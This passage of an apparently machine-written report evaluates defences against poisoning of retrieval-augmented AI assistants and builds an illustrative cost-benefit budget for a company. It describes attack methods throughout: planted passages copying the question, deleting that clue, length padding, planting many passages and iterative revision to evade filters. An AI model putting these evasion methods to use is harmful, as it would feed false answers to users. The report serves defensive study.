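Some designs therefore rate each source on its record. Kumar and Sahaym simulated a system in which reviewers label documents as planted or harmless and the source's rating changes accordingly. After building up a long clean record, a source could submit 19 documents that reviewers confirmed as planted before its rating fell to that of an unknown source. When the assumed share of planted documents was lower, its rating fell that far after only three. Stricter ratings also penalise honest sources when reviewers make mistakes. In the version that allowed 19 planted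 documents, an honest source would fall below an unknown one if reviewers wrongly labelled more than 11.5% of its documents as planted.

There is little evidence of how well such schemes work in practice. Kumar and Sahaym do not count any result that used the source's identity as evidence of detection, because in their main experiments that identity always revealed whether a document was planted. For a closed store, the main expense is likely to be the staff who approve documents rather than the software that checks signatures.

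### Computing costs and delays

Kumar and Sahaym timed filters on an ordinary desktop processor, with ten passages per question. A search for duplicates took 0.4 milliseconds, RAGDefender took 19 and the first stage of TrustRAG took 125. The perplexity filter took 503 milliseconds and the contradiction check took 7,258. Users would not notice the fastest filters, but a seven-second delay would be unacceptable in most chatbots.

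The delay usually matters more than the computing cost. If a comparable processor costs $0.50 an hour to rent, running a perplexity filter on a million questions costs about $70, and even the contradiction check costs about $1,000.

Defences that call a language model cost more to run. RobustRAG needs one call for each passage and another to combine the answers. TrustRAG's second stage adds two calls on top of the one that writes the answer. Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender costs less than $0.01 per iteration, compared with an average of $17.85 for RobustRAG. If $17.85 were the price per question, RobustRAG would be prohibitively expensive, at almost $18 million for a million questions.

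An "iteration" in this price comparison must cover more than one question and probably covers 10,000. RobustRAG cost $59.00 with GPT-4o and $41.30 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. At the models' mid-2024 prices of $5 and $3.50 per million input tokens, each sum buys 11.8 million tokens. Kim and colleagues calculated charges over 100 inferences and repeated every experiment 100 times, which makes 10,000 answers. If the sums cover all of them, each answer used 1,180 tokens, about the length of ten short passages. The electricity figure for LLaMA-7B, an open model, is consistent with this reading. At 10.8 seconds each, 10,000 answers take 30 hours, so the reported $1.56 is about 5 cents an hour, a plausible power cost for one graphics card.

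On that reading, RobustRAG costs an average of 0.18 cents per question, or 0.59 cents with GPT-4o, which comes to about $1,800 or $5,900 per million questions. RAGDefender's figure is too low because, for open models, the comparison counts only the graphics card's electricity, and RAGDefender doesn't use a graphics card. It took 0.774 seconds of processor time per question, which comes to about $110 per million questions at $0.50 an hour. RobustRAG therefore costs about 15 to 55 times as much as RAGDefender, rather than the more than 1,700 times that the published averages suggest.

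The times in the same comparison do seem to be per question, and RobustRAG averages 9.6 seconds. RAGDefender takes 0.774 seconds, about 40 times the delay that Kumar and Sahaym measured. Their test used a much smaller embedding model, which probably explains most of the difference.

### The clue in the test data

Most of these filters have done well in tests against PoisonedRAG, whose texts open with a copy of the target question. This copy makes the texts easy to detect, because harmless documents rarely contain a user's question word for word. Kumar and Sahaym examined how much the published results depend on clues like this.

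They surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, they could confirm that the planted texts contained the question. Five used texts with a different giveaway, such as a passage repeated up to ten times. In one of these, word count alone distinguished planted documents from harmless ones almost perfectly. Two evaluations used texts with neither kind of giveaway, and the other six did not publish enough information to tell.

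Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice. Without this rate, a low miss rate proves very little, because a filter that blocks every document also has a miss rate of zero.

Kumar and Sahaym then took PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions and deleted only the copied question. In their store of about 24,000 documents, the system retrieved 93% of the altered texts, down from 99%. Among the filters that had worked, RAGuard (not the six-call defence of the same name mentioned earlier) weakened the most, with its miss rate rising from 19.1% to 76.3%. It compares how predictable the two halves of a document are, measures how similar the document is to the question, and blocks documents with extreme values.

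| Filter | Miss rate with the question copied | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8%, 38.8% |
| Search for the copied question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

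The last row shows results for a trivial program that mainly checks whether a document contains the question. On the original texts it did better than RAGuard on both measures, so a good result on those texts is no evidence that a filter can recognise false content.

Deleting the question also makes the planted texts harder to retrieve from a large store. In a store of millions of passages, the top five results contained an average of 4.79 planted texts when the texts included the copied question and 2.40 when they didn't. Multiplying these averages by RAGuard's miss rates gives about 0.9 and 1.8 planted texts reaching the model per question. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different retrievers, but it suggests that an attacker does better to copy the question when there is no filter, and would get about twice as many texts past RAGuard by leaving it out.

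TrustRAG and RAGDefender worked better because they check for near-identical texts, which the attacker had still supplied. But when Kumar and Sahaym ran the TrustRAG developers' code on the top five passages, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and for 84 the filter left the model with nothing to read. That prevents a false answer, but it also keeps users from finding the correct one, which may be all an attacker wants.

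### Thresholds and false alarms

A filter typically gives each document a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it does not show how the filter performs at the threshold the operator has chosen.

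In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on medical questions, the planted texts were originally much shorter than the harmless ones. When they lengthened the planted texts with meaningless filler, a filter they had trained still had an AUROC of 0.953, but its miss rate at the existing threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. The miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage rose from zero to 82.7%.

Resetting the threshold to block 5% of harmless documents repaired part of this damage, though the trained filter still missed 32.1% of the planted texts. An operator can set such a threshold using its own harmless documents, without having seen the attack. But when the planted texts had neither the copied question nor an unusual length, the AUROC fell to 0.503, roughly chance, so no threshold would have helped. Hiding the texts this way also meant that only 18% of them were still retrieved.

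False alarms are a larger burden than they appear from the percentages, because most documents are harmless. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year from five passages each, and one passage in 1,000 is planted. At the rates measured with the copied question, RAGuard would block about 4,000 planted passages and 325,000 harmless ones, or about 80 false alarms for every planted passage it caught. Without the copied question, there would be more than 250 false alarms for each one caught. If false alarms were independent, over a quarter of all questions would lose at least one harmless passage. Staff could not review so many alerts, so the filter would have to block passages without human review, and the company would have to accept the poorer answers.

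The preprint has several weaknesses, most of which Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge. They used 40 questions per subject area, stores of 21,000 to 34,000 documents and a single retriever. Except when they tested TrustRAG's and RAGDefender's released code, they ran their own versions of other people's defences. They also generated the planted texts themselves in most tests. They hoped to predict which filters would fail by looking at how the planted texts were constructed, but their predictions were wrong for 40 of 90 individual combinations of subject, attack and filter. A conference rejected an earlier version of the work, and they withdrew all its results. They also found that in a later draft they had blamed another team's filter for a fault in their own code.

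These weaknesses make the exact rates unreliable. They matter less for the comparison with and without the copied question, which used PoisonedRAG's own texts and changed nothing else.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

Even when a defence changes the answers, it may not make them safer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared four answers to each question: from clean passages and from poisoned ones, each with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's target answer and the model stayed the same. This design shows how many of the attacker's answers a defence prevents and how many it introduces on other questions. The net benefit is

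Net reduction = prevented − introduced

One test of TrustRAG used PoisonedRAG's texts with 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered each question from five passages. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the 100 undefended answers. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of these, but it appeared in 20 others that had not contained it before, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make TrustRAG appear to stop a third of them.

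That count used string matching, as PoisonedRAG did, so an answer such as "one source claims X, but this is wrong" counted as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only six of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14 introduced cases, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

They then had another language model judge whether each answer actually endorsed the attacker's claim. The two scoring rules gave very different results for the same answers:

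| Attacker's successes per 100 questions, one planted passage | No defence | RobustRAG's keyword method | Warning in the prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, string matching | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, judged endorsement | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, string matching | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, judged endorsement | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG cuts the attacker's successes from 35 to 11 under judged endorsement, but it looks useless under string matching. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG does much better than RobustRAG's method under judged endorsement but slightly worse under string matching.

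On HotpotQA, the judge could not classify nine of the undefended answers and ten of those with TrustRAG. Even if all ten were endorsements and none of the nine were, TrustRAG would still have reduced endorsements from 35 to 21. In a blind check, people agreed with 64 of the judge's 69 definite verdicts on endorsement, but the judge had marked another 26 answers as uncertain.

Endorsement is the better basis for estimating losses because readers are unlikely to act on a claim that the answer rejects. It is also imperfect, as the fabricated amendment notices in the building-regulation experiment show. Operators should choose the scoring rule that best matches what their users might do.

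Saving incomplete answers can also make a defence look better than it is. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of each answer from RobustRAG's method. On HotpotQA, the attacker appeared to succeed 23 times with one planted passage and 26 times with five. When Dahal and Xiong recovered the full answers, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

The prompt's warning to be careful about unreliable evidence made matters worse, but a warning helped the ten more recent models that Bi and colleagues tested. The age and size of the models may explain the difference, though the tasks and warnings also differed. A warning is almost free to add, but an operator should test it on its own model first.

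It is still unclear how much TrustRAG harms answers when there is no attack. Zhou and colleagues found no overall loss of accuracy with Mistral-Nemo. Dahal and Xiong tested 200 clean questions from each set, but the judge could not tell whether TrustRAG had answered correctly on 147 of the HotpotQA questions and 139 of the others. Half of the answers were longer than 170 words, which made them hard to compare with a short correct answer. Vague answers may also be of little use to the person asking, even if they resist an attack.

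### More planted passages

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that use the retriever's passage scores. A planted passage that closely matches the question scores far above the genuine ones, and the system refuses to answer when the detector finds such a gap. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of clean questions. The detector caught 59 of the attacker's 60 successes with one planted passage per HotpotQA question, but none of the 96 successes with five.

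This happened because all five retrieved passages were now planted and had similarly high scores, so there was no gap between scores to detect. Even with a much looser threshold that allowed false alarms on 20% of clean questions, no detector caught more than four of the 96. Similarly, with another model, the detector went from catching 78 of 80 successful attacks to none of 100.

TrustRAG did much better against five planted passages, because its first stage then had near-identical texts to find. It reduced the attacker's successes on HotpotQA, as measured by string matching, from 96 to 32. An operator might therefore combine the score detector, for a single planted passage, with clustering, for many. But on Natural Questions the detector caught only half of the successful attacks even with one planted passage, so the combination would still miss some attacks.

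These results come from adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG. The 100 questions in each setting share planted passages in groups of ten, so they provide less information than 100 independent tests. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG did not change the net number of successful attacks, with an uncertainty range from 12 more successes to 13 fewer.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attackers in most of these experiments did not try to evade the defence, but developers increasingly test against adaptive attackers, who do. Kim and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how RAGDefender works and makes the planted passages less alike. With two planted passages for every harmless one, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% when there was no defence. Attacks that changed vocabulary and sentence structure succeeded 8% to 13% of the time. An attacker who planted several groups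 of texts, each promoting a different false answer, succeeded 18% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that planted texts must keep certain key terms to stay relevant to the question, which limits how far they can vary. They leave stronger attackers to future research.

Kumar and Sahaym gave their attacker more opportunity to learn. The attacker could check up to 500 times per document whether their trained filter would let it through, and could revise the text after each check. The filter's miss rate rose from 3% to 97.7%. They then gave the same documents to filters that the attacker had not targeted:

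| Filter | Miss rate before and after | False-positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 16%, 90% | 12%, 12% |
| RAGDefender | 0%, 37% | 4%, 24% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0%, 7% | 20%, 49% |

TrustRAG still caught most of the planted documents, but only by blocking almost half of the harmless ones. An attacker who targeted each filter directly would presumably do even better. However, the system retrieved 87% of the planted documents after the revisions, down from 99%.

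The increase in RAGuard's miss rate from 16% to 90% may overstate the effect of adapting. The preprint describes the starting texts as having no copied question, but the 16% is much closer to RAGuard's earlier miss rate with the question (19.1%) than without it (76.3%). If the starting texts did contain the question, deleting it could account for most of the increase.

Checking a document 500 times costs $5 at one cent per question. If an AI search engine lists its sources, the attacker can tell that a cited page passed the filter, but an uncited page may have passed too. The operator can make this checking harder by limiting how many similar questions each user may ask. In a closed store, an outsider usually can't ask any.

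Attackers have also adapted to attention-based filtering. Choudhary and colleagues built attacks that try to influence the answer without attracting unusual attention, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. They argue that this shows how hard it is to control an answer without leaving a trace, since an attacker who reduces the trace also tends to lose influence. This seems reasonable while planted passages are in the minority. They consider a majority impractical because planting and maintaining so many texts is expensive. That is probably true for a popular subject, but in a data void, pages on a few cheap domains may outnumber the genuine ones.

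More determined attackers may do better than any of these tests indicate. Kumar and Sahaym say their attacker put in far less effort than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2026 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed published defences against prompt injection. RobustRAG's certificate holds however hard the attacker tries, but only if the number of planted passages stays within a limit. The defence also lowers accuracy for every user.

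An operator that has to choose a miss rate for its own calculations should therefore consider who is likely to attack. Suppose nine attackers in ten use published texts unchanged and one adapts. With the rates measured for RAGuard, the filter would miss

0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 90% = 26%

of the planted documents. If half of the attackers adapt, it would miss about 55%. Dropping the copied question is so easy that the second assumption is probably the safer one for any system worth attacking.

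## Setting an organisation's defence budget

A filter that catches most planted text can still cost more than it saves, because it runs on every question while an attack affects only a few. The following worked example compares the filter's cost with the losses it prevents. The inputs are illustrative and none comes from a real company, although a few are close to rates that researchers have measured.

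### One company's expected loss

Suppose the staff of a wholesale distributor ask an assistant 1,000,000 questions a year about products, prices and suppliers. The assistant answers from the company's own store, which includes catalogues that suppliers send in. An attacker plants text that steers buyers towards an overpriced product, and 10,000 of the year's questions concern that kind of product. The planted text reaches the model for 60% of them, and the model endorses it in 40% of those cases. Staff act on 5% of the bad answers, and each bad order costs $500. One campaign then costs

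10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.05 × $500 = $60,000

A campaign's $60,000 loss comes from 2,400 bad answers and 120 bad orders. If the chance of a campaign in any year is 50%, the expected annual loss is $30,000, as in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example.

### What a filter saves and what it spoils

A filter that stops 80% of the poison saves $24,000 a year. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run, and that each answer it wrongly degrades costs $0.50, or 90 seconds of an employee's time at $20 an hour. If f is the share of all answers it degrades, then

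Net saving = $24,000 − $1,000 − $0.50 × 1,000,000 × f

The net saving is zero when f is 4.6%. At 2%, which the rest of the example assumes, the filter saves $13,000. The break-even rate is low because the benefit comes from 10,000 questions, while the false alarms come from a million.

If attackers adapt and the filter's catch rate drops to 24%, the filter saves only $7,200 and the break-even share falls to about 1.2%. At a share of 2%, it loses $3,800 a year. The two catch rates are close to those that Kumar and Sahaym measured for RAGuard with and without the copied question, so a very small change in the attack could turn the filter from a good purchase into a bad one.

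RAGuard has a false-positive rate of about 6% per document. If errors are independent, about 27% of answers would lose at least one harmless passage, but many would be no worse for it. The filter breaks even if about one in six of the answers that lose a passage gets worse, or one in 22 after attackers adapt. The company would have to measure the actual share by comparing answers to its own questions with the filter on and off.

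The $24,000 also depends on the assumption that stopping 80% of the planted text prevents 80% of the loss. In PoisonedRAG, one planted passage among five still succeeded about half the time. Suppose the attacker plants five texts per question, the filter catches each one independently, and ordinary passages replace those it blocks. When Zou and colleagues varied the mix of passages for Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 100% of targets with all five passages planted, slightly more than the 97% in their main experiment. Using their success rates for each mix, an 80% catch rate lowers attack success from 100% to about 40%. The filter then prevents 60% of the loss, saves $18,000 and breaks even at 3.4%. With a 24% catch rate, it prevents only about 11% of the loss and breaks even at 0.4%. A filter's errors are probably not independent, since similar texts tend to pass or fail together,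 so the true figures should lie between these and the simpler ones. A buyer should still ask how many attacks the filter stops, rather than how many passages it blocks.

### Screening only the riskiest tenth

The company can reduce false alarms by running the filter on only the riskiest tenth of its questions. If the running cost and the number of degraded answers both fall tenfold, the yearly cost drops from $11,000 to $1,100. How much protection remains depends on coverage, c, the share of the expected loss that falls on the screened questions. If K is the cost of screening everything, selective screening is worthwhile when

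24,000 × c > K/10

and it beats screening everything when the loss it gives up is less than the cost it avoids:

24,000 × (1 − c) < 0.9 × K

| Answers degraded | Cost of screening everything | Coverage needed to pay for itself | Coverage needed to beat screening everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6,000 | 2.5% | 78% |
| 2% | $11,000 | 4.6% | 59% |
| 4.6% | $24,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | $51,000 | 21% | Any |

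Screening a tenth chosen at random would give 10% coverage. If 2% of answers are degraded, even that would pay for itself, but the company would do better to screen everything unless it could raise the coverage of selective screening above 59%. After attackers adapt, selective screening needs 15% coverage to pay for itself, and screening everything loses money.

The targeted topic makes up only 1% of questions, so screening a tenth of all questions could cover it completely, but the company doesn't know the topic in advance. It should choose which questions to screen by what a wrong answer could lead to, such as a large order or a change of bank details, because attackers can get around a list based on past attacks by choosing another subject. If the screened questions include 90% of those on the targeted topic, the selective filter saves $20,500 a year after costs, or about $5,400 once attackers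 adapt.

### When to block a passage

Every filter needs a threshold, and the best one depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a passage is poisoned, given everything the filter has detected about it. Letting the passage through has an expected cost of p times the harm of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the harm of a wrong block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

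p × (harm of a miss) > (1 − p) × (harm of a wrong block)

Dividing both sides by the harm of a wrong block, and writing ρ for the ratio of the two harms, gives pρ > 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + ρ)

Kumar and Sahaym use this rule and credit it to Elkan. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

For the distributor, letting a planted passage through costs 0.4 × 0.05 × $500 = $10 on average. Wrongly blocking a harmless passage costs $0.50, if every wrong block spoils an answer. The ratio of these costs is 20, so the threshold for blocking is a 1/21, or 4.8%, chance that the passage is planted. The company should therefore block a passage even when it is 95% likely to be harmless.

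The company should block flagged passages only on the targeted topic. Averaged over years with and without a campaign, about 3,000 of the 5 million passages retrieved each year are planted, assuming one per exposed question. A filter that catches 80% of planted passages and flags 6% of harmless ones would flag 2,400 planted passages and about 300,000 harmless ones. A flagged passage would then have only a 0.8% chance of being planted, well below the threshold for blocking. On the targeted topic alone, the filter would flag the same 2,400 planted passages but only about 2,800 harmless ones, which raises the chance to 46%, enough to justify blocking.

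A filter's suspicion score is rarely an accurate probability. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their filter on one mixture of planted and harmless documents, but when they ran it on other mixtures, its scores no longer matched the real frequencies of planted documents. In 12 of 26 combinations of subject and attack, the cost-based rule made the same decisions as a fixed 50% threshold. In five of those 12, they had set ρ to 1, which makes the two rules identical. In the other seven, obvious clues in the planted texts had pushed nearly every score close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold made no difference. On two harder sets of texts, where the scores were more spread out, the cost-based rule reduced their measure of harm by 38% and 44%.

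The rule can also include a third option, sending the passage to a person. If the reviewer is always right and a review costs R, it is cheaper than letting the passage through when $10 × p > R, and cheaper than blocking when $0.50 × (1 − p) > R. For the distributor, both conditions can hold only if R is below about $0.48, which pays for 85 seconds of work at $20 an hour. Few people could check a supplier's claim that quickly, so human review makes sense only where a wrong block costs much more than $0.50. Kumar and Sahaym assign a cost to human review but do not use it in their main experiments.

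### Which input decides the answer

The next table varies one input at a time for the filter on all questions, which saves $13,000 with the original values. The ranges are illustrative too.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Net saving | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a campaign | 50% | 5% to 100% | −$8,600 to $37,000 | 23% |
| Exposure rate | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | −$3,000 to $29,000 | 0.28 |
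| Adoption rate | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.9 | $1,000 to $43,000 | 0.18 |
| Bad answers acted on | 5% | 1% to 20% | −$6,200 to $85,000 | 2.3% |
| Cost per act | $500 | $50 to $5,000 | −$8,600 to $229,000 | $229 |
| Poison stopped | 80% | 24% to 95% | −$3,800 to $17,500 | 37% |
| Answers degraded | 2% | 0.5% to 10% | $20,500 to −$27,000 | 4.6% |
| Cost per degraded answer | $0.50 | $0.05 to $5 | $22,000 to −$77,000 | $1.15 |
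| Running cost | $1,000 | $100 to $10,000 | $13,900 to $4,000 | $14,000 |

The running cost, which vendors quote, never turns the saving into a loss. The cost per act has the largest effect, but the distributor can estimate it from its own orders. The distributor can also plant harmless test documents in a copy of the store to measure exposure and adoption, and compare a sample of answers with and without the filter to see how many it spoils. Each of these steps would narrow a range considerably.

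The company can measure the other inputs, but it can't run a test to find the yearly chance of a campaign, and a clean record is only weak evidence that the chance is low. After three years without a campaign, the yearly chance could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten years it could be as high as 26%, which is still above the break-even value. Even these figures assume that the company would have noticed a campaign. The decision to buy this filter therefore depends on whether the company believes that the yearly chance of a campaign exceeds about one in four.

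Public incident records don't settle how much to spend on defence. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranking of the main risks in applications that use language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the August 2026 edition, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. Experts' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking and incidents a quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

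OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection. Invicti, a security vendor, goes further, saying low counts mean the defences are working. Invicti may be right, but the count would also be low if few people attacked or if victims didn't report incidents. The database also doesn't show how many systems were in use without an incident, so nobody can use it to derive a yearly probability or to confirm or rule out the assumed 50%. While that number remains a guess, the safest purchases are defences that would pay for themselves even if attacks were unlikely.

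### Comparing the filter with other controls

The distributor could also lower other factors in the loss chain. The costs and success rates below are as invented as the rest:

- **Checking outside documents.** Staff spend ten minutes on each of 2,400 documents a year before it enters the store, which costs $8,000 and prevents 80% of campaigns.
- **Approval for large orders.** A second person spends ten minutes on each of the 1,200 large orders a year that rely on the assistant. This costs $4,000 and catches 70% of the bad orders.
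- **Monitoring.** Staff spend about three hours a week asking the assistant test questions and reading its logs, at $3,000 a year. They find and delete planted text early enough to halve the loss from a campaign.

| Control | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net saving | Chance of a campaign at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for large orders | $4,000 | 70% | $17,000 | 9.5% |
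| Checking outside documents | $8,000 | 80% | $16,000 | 17% |
| Monitoring | $3,000 | 50% | $12,000 | 10% |
| Filter, riskiest tenth | $1,100 | 72% | $20,500 | 2.5% |
| The same, after attackers adapt | $1,100 | 22% | $5,400 | 8.5% |
| Filter, all questions | $11,000 | 80% | $13,000 | 23% |
| The same, after attackers adapt | $11,000 | 24% | −$3,800 | 76% |

The $1,000 difference in cost between approval and document checks isn't meaningful because the inputs are invented. How each cost grows matters more. The cost of filtering rises with the number of questions, the cost of document checks with the number of documents, and the cost of approval with the number of important decisions, which is usually far smaller than the number of questions. Approval also doesn't depend on recognising the planted text, so rewording the text to get past a filter doesn't help the attacker. It does require the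 approver to consult something the attacker couldn't have written, such as a signed contract, because asking the same assistant again will catch nothing.

The controls overlap, so together they save less than the sum of their separate savings. With approval in place, $9,000 of expected loss remains. Document checks would prevent $7,200 of it but cost $8,000, and filtering all questions would prevent the same amount for $11,000. Neither is worth adding to approval, though each would be worth buying alone. Filtering only the riskiest tenth of questions is still worthwhile, because it costs $1,100 and prevents a further $6,480 of loss, or $1,940 if attackers have adapted.

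Approval plus the selective filter therefore costs $5,100 a year. Adding the remaining loss brings the total to about $7,600, or $12,200 if attackers adapt. Approval plus monitoring costs $7,000 a year, and its total is $11,500 whether or not attackers adapt. Of all the combinations of these controls, approval plus the filter has the lowest total if attackers don't adapt, and approval plus monitoring has the lowest if they do. The distributor should thus budget between $5,100 and $7,000 a year, which is 17% to 23% of its expected loss and under the Gordon–Loeb ceiling.

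For a company like this, approval comes first, then the selective filter and monitoring, then document checks, and finally a filter on every question. Monitoring is also the only one of these controls that provides evidence of how often attacks occur, a benefit the table leaves out.

The order of priorities depends on the system. A company can't approve what members of the public do after reading its chatbot's answers, so if the chatbot uses a closed document store, checking outside documents becomes the main protection. If a company's assistant searches the open web, the company can't control who writes there and can restrict sources only by excluding some altogether. Monitoring, selective screening and limits on which subjects the assistant will answer questions about then become more important.

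### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies and standards bodies also prioritise limiting a system's powers over detecting malicious text. The bluntest version of this advice is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The post rejects the comparison between the two attacks, which NIST also makes. Programmers can stop SQL injection by using database queries that never treat a user's input as a command, but a language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

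From this, David C concludes that injection is a residual risk that no product can remove. He recommends using ordinary software to enforce fixed limits on what the system can do. To set those limits, he endorses the rule that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to company files than the stranger has. He warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises logging the model's inputs, outputs and attempted actions, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones may reveal them.

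In its vocabulary of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) similarly notes that current measures don't stop every technique, and suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible. Its examples include using several models with different permissions, so that the one reading untrusted pages can't reach sensitive data, and letting the model interact with untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. NIST also treats accuracy and resistance to attack as goals that may conflict. An organisation can rule out a design if another is better on one goal and no worse on the other, but there is usually no mathematically best choice among the rest, so it has to decide which goal matters more. One way to decide is to put a price on a miss and on a degraded answer, as in the distributor's budget.

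OWASP has moved in the same direction. Its 2026 list raises "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs, from sixth place to third. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, wants enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do, on the assumption that they will sometimes be fooled (quoted in OWASP, 2026). For retrieval systems, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends accepting data only from verified sources, checking documents for hidden text, controlling who can read what, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. That entry is from the previous edition, and the 2026 list keeps the category but ranks it ninth, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports.

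National agencies have paid most attention to AI agents that act on their own. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance on adopting them carefully, written with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers five areas of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability (TechInformed). Privileges can greatly increase the distributor's losses. If its assistant could place orders itself, and half of its bad answers led to an order instead of 5%, a campaign would cost the distributor $600,000 instead of $60,000, with the same planted text and model.

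Most of this advice concerns injected instructions and is less suited to false facts. Taking away an assistant's access to the payment system doesn't stop an employee from believing a wrong price and paying it. For the same reason, the distributor needs a person to approve large orders even if the software can't place any. OWASP's incident data suggest that organisations underrate this problem. Practitioners ranked misinformation, which includes a model's own mistakes, near the bottom in their vote, but it ranked near the top in the recorded incidents.

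None of these recommendations includes a cost or a measured reduction in loss. A ranking of risks doesn't help much either, since the first risk on the list may be cheaper to reduce than the ninth.

### What surveys show about controls and spending

It is harder to establish how much organisations spend on securing AI than what they have been told to do. The surveys that Choi cites cover security controls rather than spending. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey, only 22% of organisations applied their access-control rules consistently, and 79% said that AI agents created routes into their systems that were hard to monitor. IBM's 2025 survey found that 97% of the organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI.

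The 97% figure is weak evidence that missing controls lead to incidents, because nearly all organisations without an incident may have lacked them too. Still, the surveys together suggest that many companies have not yet restricted their assistants' access, the step that official guidance puts first. This mostly takes staff time, so it might not appear in a security budget even where a company has done it.

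An average of other companies' spending would be a poor guide to the distributor's budget, because two companies of the same size can need very different budgets. For example, increasing the distributor's cost per act from $500 to $5,000 raises its expected loss from $30,000 to $300,000, even if the number of questions, employees and documents stays the same.

### When to accept the risk or not deploy

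Accepting the risk is better when even the cheapest useful control costs more than it saves. For the distributor, that happens when the yearly chance of a campaign is below 2.5%, or below 8.5% if attackers adapt. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $600 a year, and the distributor should spend nothing beyond its existing ordinary security. The company should review the figures when it connects the assistant to new sources or gives it new powers, since either can multiply the loss.

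A company whose customers bear part of the loss should count their share too before it calls a risk acceptable.

Averages also don't distinguish a frequent small loss from a rare ruinous one. A 0.6% chance of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $30,000, the same as the distributor's yearly risk. A company that could not survive a $5 million loss should be willing to pay more than $30,000 a year to protect itself, whether by buying insurance, limiting the size of any single transaction, or keeping the assistant out of decisions that could cause such a loss.

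Where protection is too expensive or too weak, the distributor can stop the assistant from answering questions on one topic and keep it for the rest. Suppose that looking up an answer by hand takes three minutes, or $1 of staff time. Refusing all 10,000 questions on the targeted topic then costs $10,000 and removes the whole $30,000 expected loss, provided that staff use documents the attacker can't change. If attackers don't adapt, approval and the selective filter are cheaper, at a total of $7,600, but if they do, refusing is cheaper than the best alternative, which totals $11,500. An assistant that covered only this topic would therefore not be worth deploying if attackers adapt. The full assistant saves $1 on each of a million questions, so the cost of poisoning is far too small to justify withdrawing it entirely.

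Withdrawing from a topic works only if the company can tell which topic is at risk. If it had to refuse a tenth of all questions to be safe, it would lose $100,000 a year, more than three times the expected loss.

In Choi's model, the best choice can change abruptly from limited use to none. In the earlier example with a capability of 4, the best scope of deployment falls from 1 to 0 when the measure of how badly a breach spreads rises from 4 to just above 5. Better containment would reverse this change. Choi therefore treats access controls and data separation as investments that make wider deployment possible, distinct from yearly spending on monitoring and response.

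David C applies a simpler test. If the system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, the task may not be a good use for a language model. An assistant that changes suppliers' bank details based on incoming email, without a person checking, would fail that test at most companies. It would probably pass if it only drafted the change and an employee confirmed it by calling the supplier on a number already on file.
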